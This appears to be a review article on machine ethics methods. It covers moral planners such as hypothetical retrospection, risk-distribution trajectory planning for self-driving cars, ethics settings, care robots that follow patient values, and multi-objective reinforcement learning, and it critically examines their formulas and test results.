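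The planner compares policies by hypothetical retrospection, a procedure that Hansson devised for people. It goes through each possible outcome and checks whether the decision would look wrong in hindsight, given what the agent knew when it chose. In an example that Kolker and colleagues take from Hansson, someone can choose either an apple or a coin toss that could win them a holiday in Hawaii. If they toss the coin and lose, they get nothing, but they can defend the choice because the chance was a good one. If they take the apple, they will regret giving up that chance, so they should toss the coin.

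The 2025 version applies this to policies:

1. It works out every history a policy could produce, with its probability.
2. A theory objects to a history if a rival policy could have turned out better by that theory and also had better prospects by that theory at the start.
3. The planner cancels the objection if a higher-ranked theory prefers the policy under examination to the rival.
4. It adds up the probabilities of the histories that draw objections, counting a history once for each theory that objects. It chooses the policy with the lowest total, called its non-acceptability.

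The requirement about prospects in step 2 stops the planner from treating bad luck as a bad decision. Unlike the constrained planner, this planner always returns a policy, because some policy always has the lowest total.

When utilitarianism is the only theory, the procedure selects exactly the policies with the highest expected utility. There is no objection to such a policy, because no alternative has better prospects, while there is at least one objection to any other policy. The procedure therefore sends the hospital robot through the busy corridor. Adding an equally ranked rule against injuring people does not change this choice. The busy corridor scores 0.0001, the chance of an injury, while the empty route scores 1, because a fast delivery would always have been better. If the rule ranks first, the robot takes the empty route, however small the chance of injury.

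### The stolen insulin

The main test case comes from earlier work on moral argument. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to take it. In the simplest version, a delivery will arrive in two hours. If Hal waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving is 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die.

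With each death valued at −10, waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and stealing −5. Under utilitarianism, there is therefore an objection to waiting in every history where Hal dies, which gives waiting a non-acceptability of 0.84. Under a ban on stealing, there is an objection in every history where Hal steals, which gives stealing a non-acceptability of 1.0. If the two theories rank equally, Hal should wait. If utilitarianism ranks first, stealing's higher expected utility cancels the objections under the ban, and Hal should steal.

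The first verdict shows a weakness in the procedure, which weighs objections by their probability but not their severity. A theft that is certain to happen therefore outweighs an 84% chance of death, and would still do so if each death were valued at −1,000.

Kolker and colleagues use a two-stage heuristic search to find policies in larger problems. The first stage starts from the initial state and expands only states that a promising policy could reach. For each state and time, it keeps a list of expected results under every measure and discards any policy that is worse than another on one measure and no better on the rest. The second stage applies hypothetical retrospection to the remaining policies. Designers can also set a goal and a budget for reaching it, which stops an investment program, for example, from bankrupting its owner by giving to charity.

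In the larger test, the delivery was 200 minutes away. Hal had a 60% chance of dying in each ten minutes he went without insulin, and a 20% chance of being arrested on his way to Carla's house. Carla had a 10% chance of dying in each ten minutes she went without her insulin.

| Theories applied | Choice | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
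| Carla's welfare ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked first | Steal | 0 |
| Both welfares and a ban on stealing, ranked equally | Steal | 0.237 |

The chance that Carla dies explains the 0.109 better than Kolker and colleagues' suggestion that Hal may steal and die anyway. If Hal needs two ten-minute steps to get the insulin, he succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128. Carla then has an 85% chance of dying in the remaining 18 steps, and 0.128 × 0.85 = 0.109. The ban adds the 0.128 chance of a theft, which gives 0.237. When the researchers replaced the ban with a rule that allowed theft with compensation, Hal left the larger of two possible sums of money and the figure was 0.147.

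The plan therefore gives Hal about a 13% chance of survival, instead of almost none, but carries about an 11% chance that Carla dies. The researchers think the plan matches intuition, since Hal's life is at greater risk. But the procedure would also recommend stealing if doing so gave Hal a 1% chance of survival and Carla a 50% chance of death. Waiting would score almost 1, because Hal would nearly always die having missed a small chance of survival, and stealing would score only 0.5.

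Goals can also hide objections to a policy. When the researchers made having insulin a goal and set a budget, stealing scored 0 even with the ban on it in force, probably because the budget had ruled out every policy that avoided theft and left no alternative on which to base an objection.

The planner took only 44 to 59 milliseconds on a laptop, but the problem had just 286 combinations of state and time, and the search still had to expand 243 of them in the tests without a goal. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how well the method would work on a realistic robot.

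### Adding up deviations over time

*Mechanical Conscience* builds its running total of deviations from a set of norms. Each norm, such as keeping a minimum distance, has a function that is negative when the agent violates it, and more negative the worse the violation. The deviation at any moment is the weighted sum of the violations:

deviation = Σ weight × max(0, −norm value)

A filter then adjusts the controller's proposed action. It chooses the action that minimises the squared distance from the proposal plus a multiple of the deviation, so it changes the proposal no more than it needs to. The running total of deviations, with later ones discounted, is the agent's "mechanical guilt", which a human supervisor can monitor.

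The method only partly catches small lapses that add up. The filter checks only the current step and ignores guilt already accumulated. A robot that passes patients a thousand times at just over the minimum distance also accumulates no guilt, because every step satisfies the norm. The discounting is odd too, because with a factor of 0.99, a violation at step 100 adds only 37% as much guilt as the same violation at the start.

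A second version plans ahead by maximising task reward minus a weight β times the deviation. This evaluates whole trajectories, but it combines task and ethics in one total, which Svegliato and colleagues set out to avoid. Their duties principle already limits a policy's total expected penalty, so the idea is less new than the proposal implies. The paper proves that the deviation is zero exactly when the agent satisfies every norm, that a best correction exists under mild conditions, and that raising β never increases the expected guilt of the best policy. None of these results guarantees that the remaining guilt will be small.

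The main evidence is a simulation of four agents crossing a shared space to reach their own goals, repeated 200 times for each version of the filter.

| Filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Norms for each agent alone | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Also norms for pairs of agents | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Also a norm against group deadlock | 2.4% | 91.5% |

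Nearly all the improvement came from adding the norm that agents should keep apart, which shows that norms covering each agent separately can miss harms that arise between agents. The results don't show whether accumulating deviations helps, because no version of the filter kept the norms but dropped the accumulation. According to the paper, the method has not yet been compared with ethical governors or other techniques for safe learning.

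### Where the probabilities come from

The designers of these systems mostly chose the probabilities themselves. Svegliato and colleagues chose the 20% chance of heavy traffic, and Kolker and colleagues chose Hal's chance of dying. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* observes that people routinely turn uncertainty about what they know into a definite probability, such as a 90% chance of rain, because they cannot keep every open question in mind. This makes decisions manageable, but the planner then treats a guess like a measured frequency.

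Small errors in estimated probabilities can reverse a decision. The hospital robot chooses the busy corridor as long as the chance of injury is below about 1 in 5,000, only twice the assumed figure. To be 95% confident that the true chance is below that level, the hospital would need about 15,000 trips through the corridor without an injury, and those trips would expose patients to the risk.

Some moral principles tolerate such errors better than others. A ban on certain states depends only on which outcomes are possible, so it still holds if the designer has misjudged their probabilities, whereas a limit on expected violations may be exceeded. Suppose a car may drive at normal speed in heavy traffic an average of once per trip, and the designer estimates that each road has a 0.2 probability of heavy traffic. The car can then plan to drive at normal speed on five roads whatever the traffic,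 since 5 × 0.2 = 1. If the true probability is 0.4, it will break the rule twice per trip on average, but its planner will still classify the policy as moral.

MDPs also assume that the robot knows which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, the robot instead estimates its state from what it observes. One early proposal treated the right values similarly, as a single true ethical utility function that the robot cannot observe directly and must infer. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) criticises this approach.

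Nashed and colleagues tested a planner with uninformative probabilities on the lane-merging problem by replacing the model of how the car's moves affect others with one that made every effect equally likely. The utilitarian car had always given way at low tolerances, but now it drove on at every tolerance, although many people would expect such uncertainty to make a car more careful. Giving way and driving on appeared to affect the other cars equally, so the utilitarian principle permitted both and the car chose the faster option.

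*Mechanical Conscience* proposes countering this with an extra penalty whenever a classifier is uncertain whether an action is acceptable. This could make an agent more careful when it detects that it lacks information, but the reported simulations do not test that. The extra penalty would not apply when the classifier was confident but wrong.

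## Distributing risk among road users

A car driving between a truck and a cyclist distributes risk by its position in the lane. Moving towards the cyclist increases the risk to the cyclist, while moving towards the truck increases the risk to the car's occupants. A planner that only adds up expected utility, like the hospital robot's, doesn't account for who bears the risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that calculates the risk to each road user separately and is designed to distribute it fairly.

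Geisslinger and colleagues start from ordinary driving, where a car chooses among many trajectories and can't be certain what will happen on any of them. Much of the debate about self-driving cars has instead concerned crash dilemmas, in which a car must hit one person or another. Geisslinger and colleagues follow a European Commission expert group in treating these dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk. Franziska Poszler told European Scientist that applying traditional ethical theories had led to a dead end, because in many traffic situations every option violates some principle. Probabilities let the car's planner compare such options.

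### From trajectories to risks

Ten times a second, the planner goes through these steps:

1. It generates candidate trajectories for the next two seconds by combining different positions across the road with different speeds.
2. A neural network predicts where each of the other road users will go. For each moment it gives a most likely position and a normal distribution around it.
3. For each trajectory, the planner calculates the probability *p* of a collision, which is roughly the share of that distribution lying in the space the car would occupy.
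4. It estimates the harm *H* that each person would suffer in the collision, from 0 to 1.
5. It multiplies the two to get that person's risk, R = p × H, and keeps the highest value over the two seconds.

The harm estimate starts from how abruptly a collision would change a road user's velocity. For road user A hit by B, with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions, the change is:

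Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, Δv is 9.4 metres per second for the cyclist and 0.6 for the car. The planner then converts this into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The team fitted the three constants to American crash records, with separate values for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area reflects which part of a vehicle is hit. H is the probability of a serious injury or worse, and it does not depend on a person's age or sex.

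### Five principles and one cost

Under one of the five principles, a trajectory is acceptable only if its risk is no higher than a maximum, R ≤ R_max. If no trajectory meets this limit, the planner uses the best one available and ignores comfort and progress until the danger has passed.

The other four principles each contribute a cost. For *n* road users with risks R₁ to R_n, these are:

- lowest overall risk: J_B = (R₁ + … + R_n) / n
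- equal treatment: J_E = the sum of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs, divided by the number of pairs
- priority for the worst-off: J_M = (highest H_i)^γ, where γ is at least 1
- responsibility: J_R = the sum of r_i × R_i, where r_i is at least 0 and below 1

The third cost ignores probability. Because collision probabilities are usually tiny, harms are much larger than risks, and the exponent γ shrinks the harms to a similar size. In the fourth, r_i is a person's share of responsibility for the danger, which someone might bear for running a red light, for example. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that accounting for responsibility will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. Motor vehicles always bear a little responsibility because their mass makes them dangerous.

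The planner combines the four costs using weights *w*:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

It adds costs for comfort and progress and takes the trajectory with the lowest total.

The division by *n* in the last term comes from Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The 2022 formula lacks it, so the planner could gain by endangering people it held responsible. With three road users, the risk to anyone more than one-third responsible would be subtracted from the overall risk. With the division, responsibility reduces the weight given to a person's risk but never makes it negative.

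The equality cost can create a similar problem. If the safest person's risk rises slightly, J_B rises by 1/n of the increase, but J_E falls by 2/n of it. So if w_E is more than half of w_B, the planner can lower its cost by endangering the safest person, even if nobody else benefits. Philosophers call this levelling down. The 2022 simulations used equal weights, which allow it, but the weights that Geisslinger later took from a survey (w_B = 0.53, w_E = 0.12, w_M = 0.35) prevent it.

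### When the principles disagree

Suppose a car can either pass close to a cyclist or move over towards a van. Passing close carries a 1% chance of hitting the cyclist, and moving over carries a 4% chance of a milder collision with the van. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody is responsible for the danger.

| | Pass close to cyclist | Move towards van |
|---|---|---|
| Car's occupant | harm 0.1, risk 0.001 | harm 0.4, risk 0.016 |
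| Cyclist | harm 0.8, risk 0.008 | no collision |
| Van driver | no collision | harm 0.2, risk 0.008 |
| Average risk, J_B | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Average inequality, J_E | 0.0053 | 0.0107 |
| Greatest harm | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The principles of lowest overall risk and equal treatment both favour passing close to the cyclist. Priority for the worst-off favours moving towards the van, because the worst possible injury there is half as bad. Here "worst-off" has an unusual meaning, since it refers to the severity of the worst possible injury. A principle that protected the person at greatest risk would favour passing close to the cyclist, where the highest risk that anyone faces is 0.008, compared with 0.016 beside the van.

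With the survey weights and the exponent γ set to 10, the combined cost is about 0.040 for passing close to the cyclist and 0.006 for moving over, so the car moves towards the van. If γ is 25, the costs are about 0.0036 and 0.0055, so the car passes close to the cyclist. The decision changes at a γ of about 21. Geisslinger chose the exponent to bring the costs into a similar range, but in a case like this it also determines who is put in danger.

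### Who gained and who lost in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner that did not consider these risks. The dissertation repeated the comparison with the survey weights and also tested three of the principles separately. Both evaluations left out responsibility. The table below, which totals the harm from all the simulated accidents, also leaves out the maximum acceptable risk.

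| Planner | Own car | Pedestrians, cyclists and similar | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Lowest overall risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equal treatment only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

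Most of the improvement over the standard planner came from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner cut total harm by almost half. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined principles reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 1.91. Harm rose by 1.07 for people in other vehicles and by 0.51 for the car's occupants, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car itself.

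The table gives little support for combining the principles. Minimising overall risk alone led to less total harm than the combination, with less harm to the car and to other vehicles and only 0.08 more to pedestrians and cyclists. Minimising the worst harm alone led to almost as much total harm as the standard planner, probably because it disregards how likely each collision is. It protected pedestrians and cyclists better than the standard planner, but less well than even the selfish one. The small differences are also unreliable. Each injury counts for at most 1, so a single accident could account for a difference of 0.08, and two severe ones for most of the 1.91.

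The limit on acceptable risk reduced total harm more than the change from selfish to shared risk did. Setting R_max at 1 in 100,000 reduced total harm under the combined principles from 15.21 to 12.00. In one scenario, a car with a stricter limit stayed behind a slow scooter that it would otherwise have overtaken into heavy oncoming traffic. But tightening the limit further, to 1 in a million, raised total harm to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to slowing down or stopping, which can cause accidents when the surrounding traffic does not react.

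### What the simulation leaves out

The other road users in CommonRoad follow fixed paths and don't brake for the car, so some collisions in the simulation would be unlikely on a real road, such as a slow vehicle running into the car from behind. The researchers also could not test the responsibility principle, because only the simulated car could act to avoid a crash. Many of the scenarios were deliberately dangerous, so the harm totals do not indicate how often the planner would injure people in ordinary traffic.

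The simulated car also followed its planned trajectory exactly, and the risk calculation covered errors in predicting other people's movements but not errors in detecting the people themselves. On one core of a laptop processor, the prototype took about 107 milliseconds to predict others' movements and work out where they could legally go, plus about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory. With 100 trajectories, the total is nearly 0.4 seconds, about four times the interval at which the car is meant to replan. Geisslinger expects faster code and parallel processing to bring the time within that interval.

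In 2023, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) announced that it would road-test the software in its research vehicle, EDGAR. The dissertation, which the university accepted in April 2024, still listed these tests as future work.

### Later planners

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) argues that a car should also consider how predictable it is to others. If it overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its own sensors may show that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver could not have anticipated it. The paper criticises Geisslinger and colleagues for ignoring differences between road users in both uncertainty and the severity of a collision. The criticism about uncertainty is fair, but the one about severity is not, because the harm formula gives the cyclist and the car very different values.

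Their planner estimates the risk that each possible collision poses to the car and to the other road user. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a version that minimised only the car's own risk with one that weighted both risks equally. Equal weighting raised the car's risk by 7.5–8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4–22.3%. A purely altruistic version had the highest overall risk, because it exposed the car to far more danger without consistently making others much safer. These figures are the planner's own risk estimates, not injuries. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and 547 of the scenarios were variations on a T-junction.

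*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the same idea of risk to train a driving program by trial and error. The program maximises its driving reward while keeping its expected total collision risk below a threshold, much as Svegliato and colleagues' planner limited violations of duty. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the training replays them more often. In tests on recorded traffic, the program reduced risk compared with other methods without driving worse. However, it calculated the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by adding random noise to the paths they later took, which a car on the road would not know in advance.

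### Choosing weights and estimating harm

Geisslinger and colleagues did not settle on final weights, and left open whether countries or even individual owners might choose their own. In their survey, participants chose nine times between two ways of distributing risk across two people, without knowing which person they would be. The three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 81% of the 247 participants included in the analysis, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. This is reasonable evidence that the principles capture the way many people think about such choices.

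The survey is weaker evidence for the weights. Most participants were men in their twenties, largely from Germany, and they disagreed widely. Geisslinger acknowledges that averaging their answers produces a compromise rather than a consensus. The survey also measured the worst harm without the exponent γ, so a weight of 0.35 means something different in the planner than it did to the participants.

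The harm estimates have gaps too. A car can't tell how many people are in another vehicle, so the formulas count a full bus as one road user. H is the probability of a serious injury or worse, so the planner does not distinguish death from a survivable injury. The team chose not to rank death against lifelong disability. They reply that perfect information will never be available and that this should not stop engineers from starting. That is a good reason to use rough estimates, but not to treat small differences between them as morally important.

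### Rights against being put at risk

A planner that minimises a weighted cost may endanger one person to make others safer. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving ruled that cars must not weigh human lives against each other or sacrifice bystanders. Geisslinger argues that programming cars to reduce casualties can still be justified if nobody knows beforehand who will be hurt and the programming reduces each person's risk equally.

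The simulations support only part of this defence. The combined principles reduced harm to all three groups compared with the standard planner, by 23% for the car's occupants, 51% for people in other vehicles and 81% for pedestrians and cyclists. But they left two of the groups worse off than the selfish planner did. Group totals also don't show whether each individual benefits. A van driver may face extra danger, without having agreed to it, so that a cyclist faces less.

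Geisslinger points out that a car cannot ask for consent ten times a second, though people could agree in advance to the principles it follows. The maximum acceptable risk comes closest to protecting a right, because the planner cannot exceed it for comfort, speed or a lower combined cost while an acceptable trajectory exists. The limit no longer applies when there is no acceptable trajectory, although people would need its protection most in that situation.

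### Do crash dilemmas still need an answer?

According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict. In a later book, which Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save.

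Geisslinger's planner treats dilemmas like any other situation. As a collision becomes certain, *p* approaches 1 and risk approaches harm, so the car chooses whom to hit based on the estimated injuries and the weights. Whoever set those weights has in effect made the decision that Paulo and Kirchmair want the public to make.

That is a reason to examine what the weights imply in a crash, but not to design cars around crashes alone. Li and Okhrin argue that everyday choices, such as how much distance to keep and when to yield, together determine how safe and fair traffic is. In the Munich simulations, the selfish and ethical cars drove so similarly that an observer could hardly have told them apart in any one scenario. The difference appeared only when Geisslinger added up the harm across all 2,000 scenarios.

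## Who sets the values, and how

In most of the systems described so far, the designers chose the values. Geisslinger instead took his planner's weights from a survey. Other researchers have proposed letting users adjust the values, deriving them from ethicists' judgements, or building them into the rewards a machine learns from.

### Values written in by designers

In the model-checkable language that Dennis, Fisher and Winfield developed for consequence engines, the designer sets the values. The designer ranks the individuals the robot's actions could affect, then the outcomes, for instance putting people before robots and a fall before a collision. Somebody must decide these priorities beforehand. Dennis and colleagues consider the language too simple for many situations in the home, where a person's privacy can conflict with the need to report a problem.

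Anyone with access to the code can read such a ranking, and it is clear who wrote it. But the designer has to settle disputed moral questions on behalf of strangers. With self-driving cars, this may also expose the designer to legal liability.

### An ethical knob for cars

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, compare a human driver with a programmer. A driver who stays on course to save their own life, killing several pedestrians, may be able to plead a state of necessity. This defence covers people who cause harm to escape a serious danger they did not create. A programmer who writes the same choice into a car is in no danger and makes the choice in advance. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would excuse programming a car to kill several people to save one.

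One proposal would let the passenger choose the car's values with an "ethical knob". The knob would have an altruistic setting that favours other people, an impartial one that minimises deaths, and an egoistic one that favours the passenger. Because the passenger's life is at stake, the necessity defence could protect them from criminal liability, though they might still have to pay damages.

Real accidents involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns continuously. If the passenger's life has weight *x*, a third party's has weight 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of death and takes the option with the lower result. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian:

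| Passenger's weight | Swerve | Stay on course | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Stay on course |

With a weight of 0.95 on the passenger's life and 0.05 on the pedestrian's, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death, since 0.95 × 0.1 is more than 0.05 × 1. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal. They want legislators or courts to limit how selfish a setting can be, and would hold both the manufacturer and the passenger liable if the knob went beyond the limit. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings.

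The knob leaves some moral choices to the designer. Suppose that staying on course has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, while swerving has a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. The passenger is safe either way, so the knob's setting makes no difference. A car designed to minimise expected deaths would stay on course (0.9 deaths against 1.8), but one designed to minimise the highest risk to any one person would swerve. Contissa and colleagues find the choice to swerve counterintuitive. Someone who knew only that they were one of the four people outside the car would have a 22.5% chance of dying if it stayed on course and a 45% chance if it swerved.

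### One setting for everyone, or none

As Contissa and colleagues report, Gogoll and Müller argue that a single mandatory setting that minimises harm in traffic is in society's considered interest. They think personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all of them do. Suppose a selfish setting reduces its owner's risk by one unit and adds three units spread over everyone else. Each owner gains by choosing it, whatever the others do. If all owners choose it, each saves one unit and takes on about three.

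Surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that many people would choose selfishly. Participants approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers, and most seemed to oppose regulation that would require cars to minimise deaths. Contissa and colleagues therefore worry that a mandatory impartial setting would put people off self-driving cars, even if the cars were much safer than human drivers. They also expect that if manufacturers chose the setting, competition for customers would push them to favour passengers.

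The dilemma may be milder when the choice is about risk rather than certain death. Sebastian Krügel's team in Ingolstadt asked a representative sample of Germans how a self-driving car should manoeuvre in various traffic situations. Participants were willing to accept some risk to themselves for the benefit of other road users. They faced no real risk in the survey, but if people behaved this way, an adjustable ethics setting would do less damage and a mandatory one would meet less resistance.

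*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. This would avoid explicit rules about whom to sacrifice, but the car would still distribute risk among road users. Krügel's team points out that a simple rule such as braking does not avoid the question of how to distribute that risk. Without explicit rules, the public would also find it harder to see that engineers had answered that question.

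The case for a mandatory setting seems stronger, mainly because pedestrians can't choose a setting themselves. A knob with tight legal limits would be close to a mandatory setting, but would let passengers adjust it slightly.

### Care robots that follow each patient's priorities

That objection has less force in personal care, where the person who sets the values is usually the one the decision affects. In *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, Poulsen and Burmeister (2019) propose a robot whose designers fix the goals of care, such as safety and wellbeing. Each patient then ranks the values that describe how they like to be treated, such as privacy and independence, and the robot uses this ranking to choose between ways of reaching the goals.

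In one of their scenarios, a robot has brought medicine to a patient who woke up late. It has to decide whether to knock or walk in, and does not know that the patient is only partly dressed. Its decision depends on the patient's list:

- If privacy comes first, the robot knocks.
- If independence comes first, it also knocks, and does not call a human carer.
- If social contact comes first, with privacy low on the list and dignity last, it walks in and reminds the patient about the medicine.

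The robot would learn the ranking by asking patients or their guardians, listening to what they say, checking with other carers and reviewing its own interpretation. If it rarely checked, it might walk in on someone who had come to value privacy more, but a computer scientist who reviewed the design warned that a robot that checked constantly could become "insufferable".

Nobody has built the robot. Poulsen and Burmeister tested the idea by describing scenarios to four experts and then to an online sample, 50 of whom completed the survey. Of these, 45 thought the robot behaved appropriately when it knocked for the sake of privacy, and 38 thought so when it walked in for the sake of social contact. Only 12 were aged between 50 and 79, and the descriptions told everyone why the robot had acted as it did, which patients would not always know.

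Two-thirds of the survey's respondents would need to understand how the robot made decisions before trusting it, and 82% wanted to be able to change how it made them. But Poulsen and Burmeister want to embed the ranking in "computational consciousness", software based on a theory of human consciousness and so far only partly developed. They concede that patients probably could not examine or alter such a robot's ethical decision-making. An ordinary program that applied the ranking would suit these respondents better, and in the medicine scenario the ranking already determines most of the robot's decision.

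### Learning a principle from ethicists' cases

A patient's list records one person's preferences. Michael and Susan Anderson instead use their GenEth program to look for principles on which ethicists agree. *GENETH* explains how the program derives these principles from individual cases.

Each case compares two actions. An ethicist tells the program which action is right and which features matter, such as harm or benefit. The program turns each feature into a duty and scores how far each action satisfies it (a positive number) or violates it (a negative one). For each duty, it then subtracts one action's score from the other's.

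In the Andersons' example, the medicine-reminding robot mentioned earlier must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient does not agree to take a dose. If missing the dose would cause harm, notifying scores +1 for preventing harm and not notifying scores −1, a difference of 2. For respecting the patient's autonomy, notifying scores −1 and not notifying scores +1, a difference of −2. The table gives these differences for four cases, assuming that interaction with the patient is not at issue in the first three.

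| Case | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Interaction | Ethicist's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the dose would cause harm | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Notify |
| The dose would make the patient a little more comfortable | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | Do not notify |
| The dose would end debilitating symptoms | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 | Notify |
| The benefit is small, but the patient does not respond at all | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | Notify |

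The program started with no list of duties and built up its representation by detecting contradictions. At first, ending debilitating symptoms had the same scores as providing a little extra comfort, although the ethicist had judged the two cases differently. The program prompted the ethicist for an explanation, and the ethicist widened the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2. The case of the unresponsive patient produced another contradiction, which the ethicist resolved by adding interaction as a new feature.

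To find a principle, the program begins with a rule so general that it prefers every action to every other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the rule agrees with all the ethicist's judgements and with none of their opposites. The final rule prefers notifying if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Notifying is better by at least 1 at preventing harm.
- It is better by at least 1 on interaction.
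- It is better by at least 3 on benefit.
- It is worse by no more than 1 on harm, autonomy and interaction, and by no more than 3 on benefit.

When the dose would bring only a little comfort, the robot respects the refusal. The difference in benefit is 2, which is too small, and the loss of autonomy is greater than the last condition allows.

The rule can fail in cases unlike those it came from. Suppose one action prevents harm (a difference of 2) but gives up a large benefit (−4). This action satisfies the harm condition and the alternative satisfies the benefit condition, so the rule ranks each above the other. The scale for harm also has only one degree, so the robot would override a refusal as readily to prevent a headache as to prevent a stroke. An ethicist could correct both faults by adding cases, and the Andersons describe the rule's judgements on new cases as provisional.

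In *GenEth*, a version of the work presented at an AI conference, Anderson and Anderson checked principles from several domains with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is good evidence that the program judges familiar kinds of cases as ethicists do, but it does not show that patients would agree.

### Building values into rewards

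Designers of robots that learn by trial and error can express values as rewards and penalties. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many projects add an ethical reward to the ordinary one or treat ethics as a constraint. It recommends that researchers now accept that these techniques work and focus on how to represent ethics in them.

The main difficulty with an added reward is deciding how much weight to give it. If the weight is too low, an agent can earn more total reward by misbehaving. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) calculates the minimum weight that prevents this. The agent has one reward for its task and another for ethics, which penalises breaking norms and rewards praiseworthy acts.

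They illustrate the method with the Public Civility Game, in which an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin. The method has three steps:

1. It finds every policy that would be best for some ethical weight. In this game there are three.
2. It picks out the two policies with the highest ethical value.
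3. It calculates the weight at which the more ethical of these two overtakes the other.

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Take rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The total value of a policy is its task value plus an ethical weight *w* times its ethical value. Using the bin becomes best when 0.59 + 0.24*w* > 1.43 + 0.12*w*, so *w* must be above 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set it to 7.1 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action. The agent learned to use the bin, and its results settled in fewer than 1,500 rounds.

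A sufficient weight provably exists if the problem has finitely many states and actions and an ethical policy is possible. This is because the total value of the most ethical policy rises fastest as the weight increases, so it eventually exceeds that of every other policy. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the same result with a single reward for complying with norms.

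The guarantee applies to the best policy, so it helps only if the agent learns that policy. It does not cover training, when the agent learns about penalties by receiving them, so a robot that could hurt someone should train in simulation. The guarantee also depends on the ethical rewards being right. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues advise against deriving those rewards only from observed human behaviour, because the agent could then learn people's bad habits as well as their good ones.

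*Background knowledge and State of the Art*, a thesis chapter on machine ethics, objects that adding penalties and praise together lets good deeds make up for bad ones. For example, an agent might steal something to give it away. The proof rules this out when some policy breaks no norm and still earns as much praise as any policy could. The objection holds when an agent must break a norm to achieve the most praiseworthy result, as when theft is the only way to obtain the gift. The chapter also objects that the method merges different moral values into one reward, which hides conflicts between them.

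### Later tests and several values at once

The test environments have been small. *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) added a conversational agent that conducts surveys during a video game. The agent learned to gather as much information as possible while asking its questions respectfully, but it learned this with a simulated user.

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extend the guarantee to several moral values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*. They tested the method on a simulated self-driving car with three values: safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own objective). The car learned different behaviour depending on how they ranked the values, so the method can find weights that enforce whichever ranking people choose.

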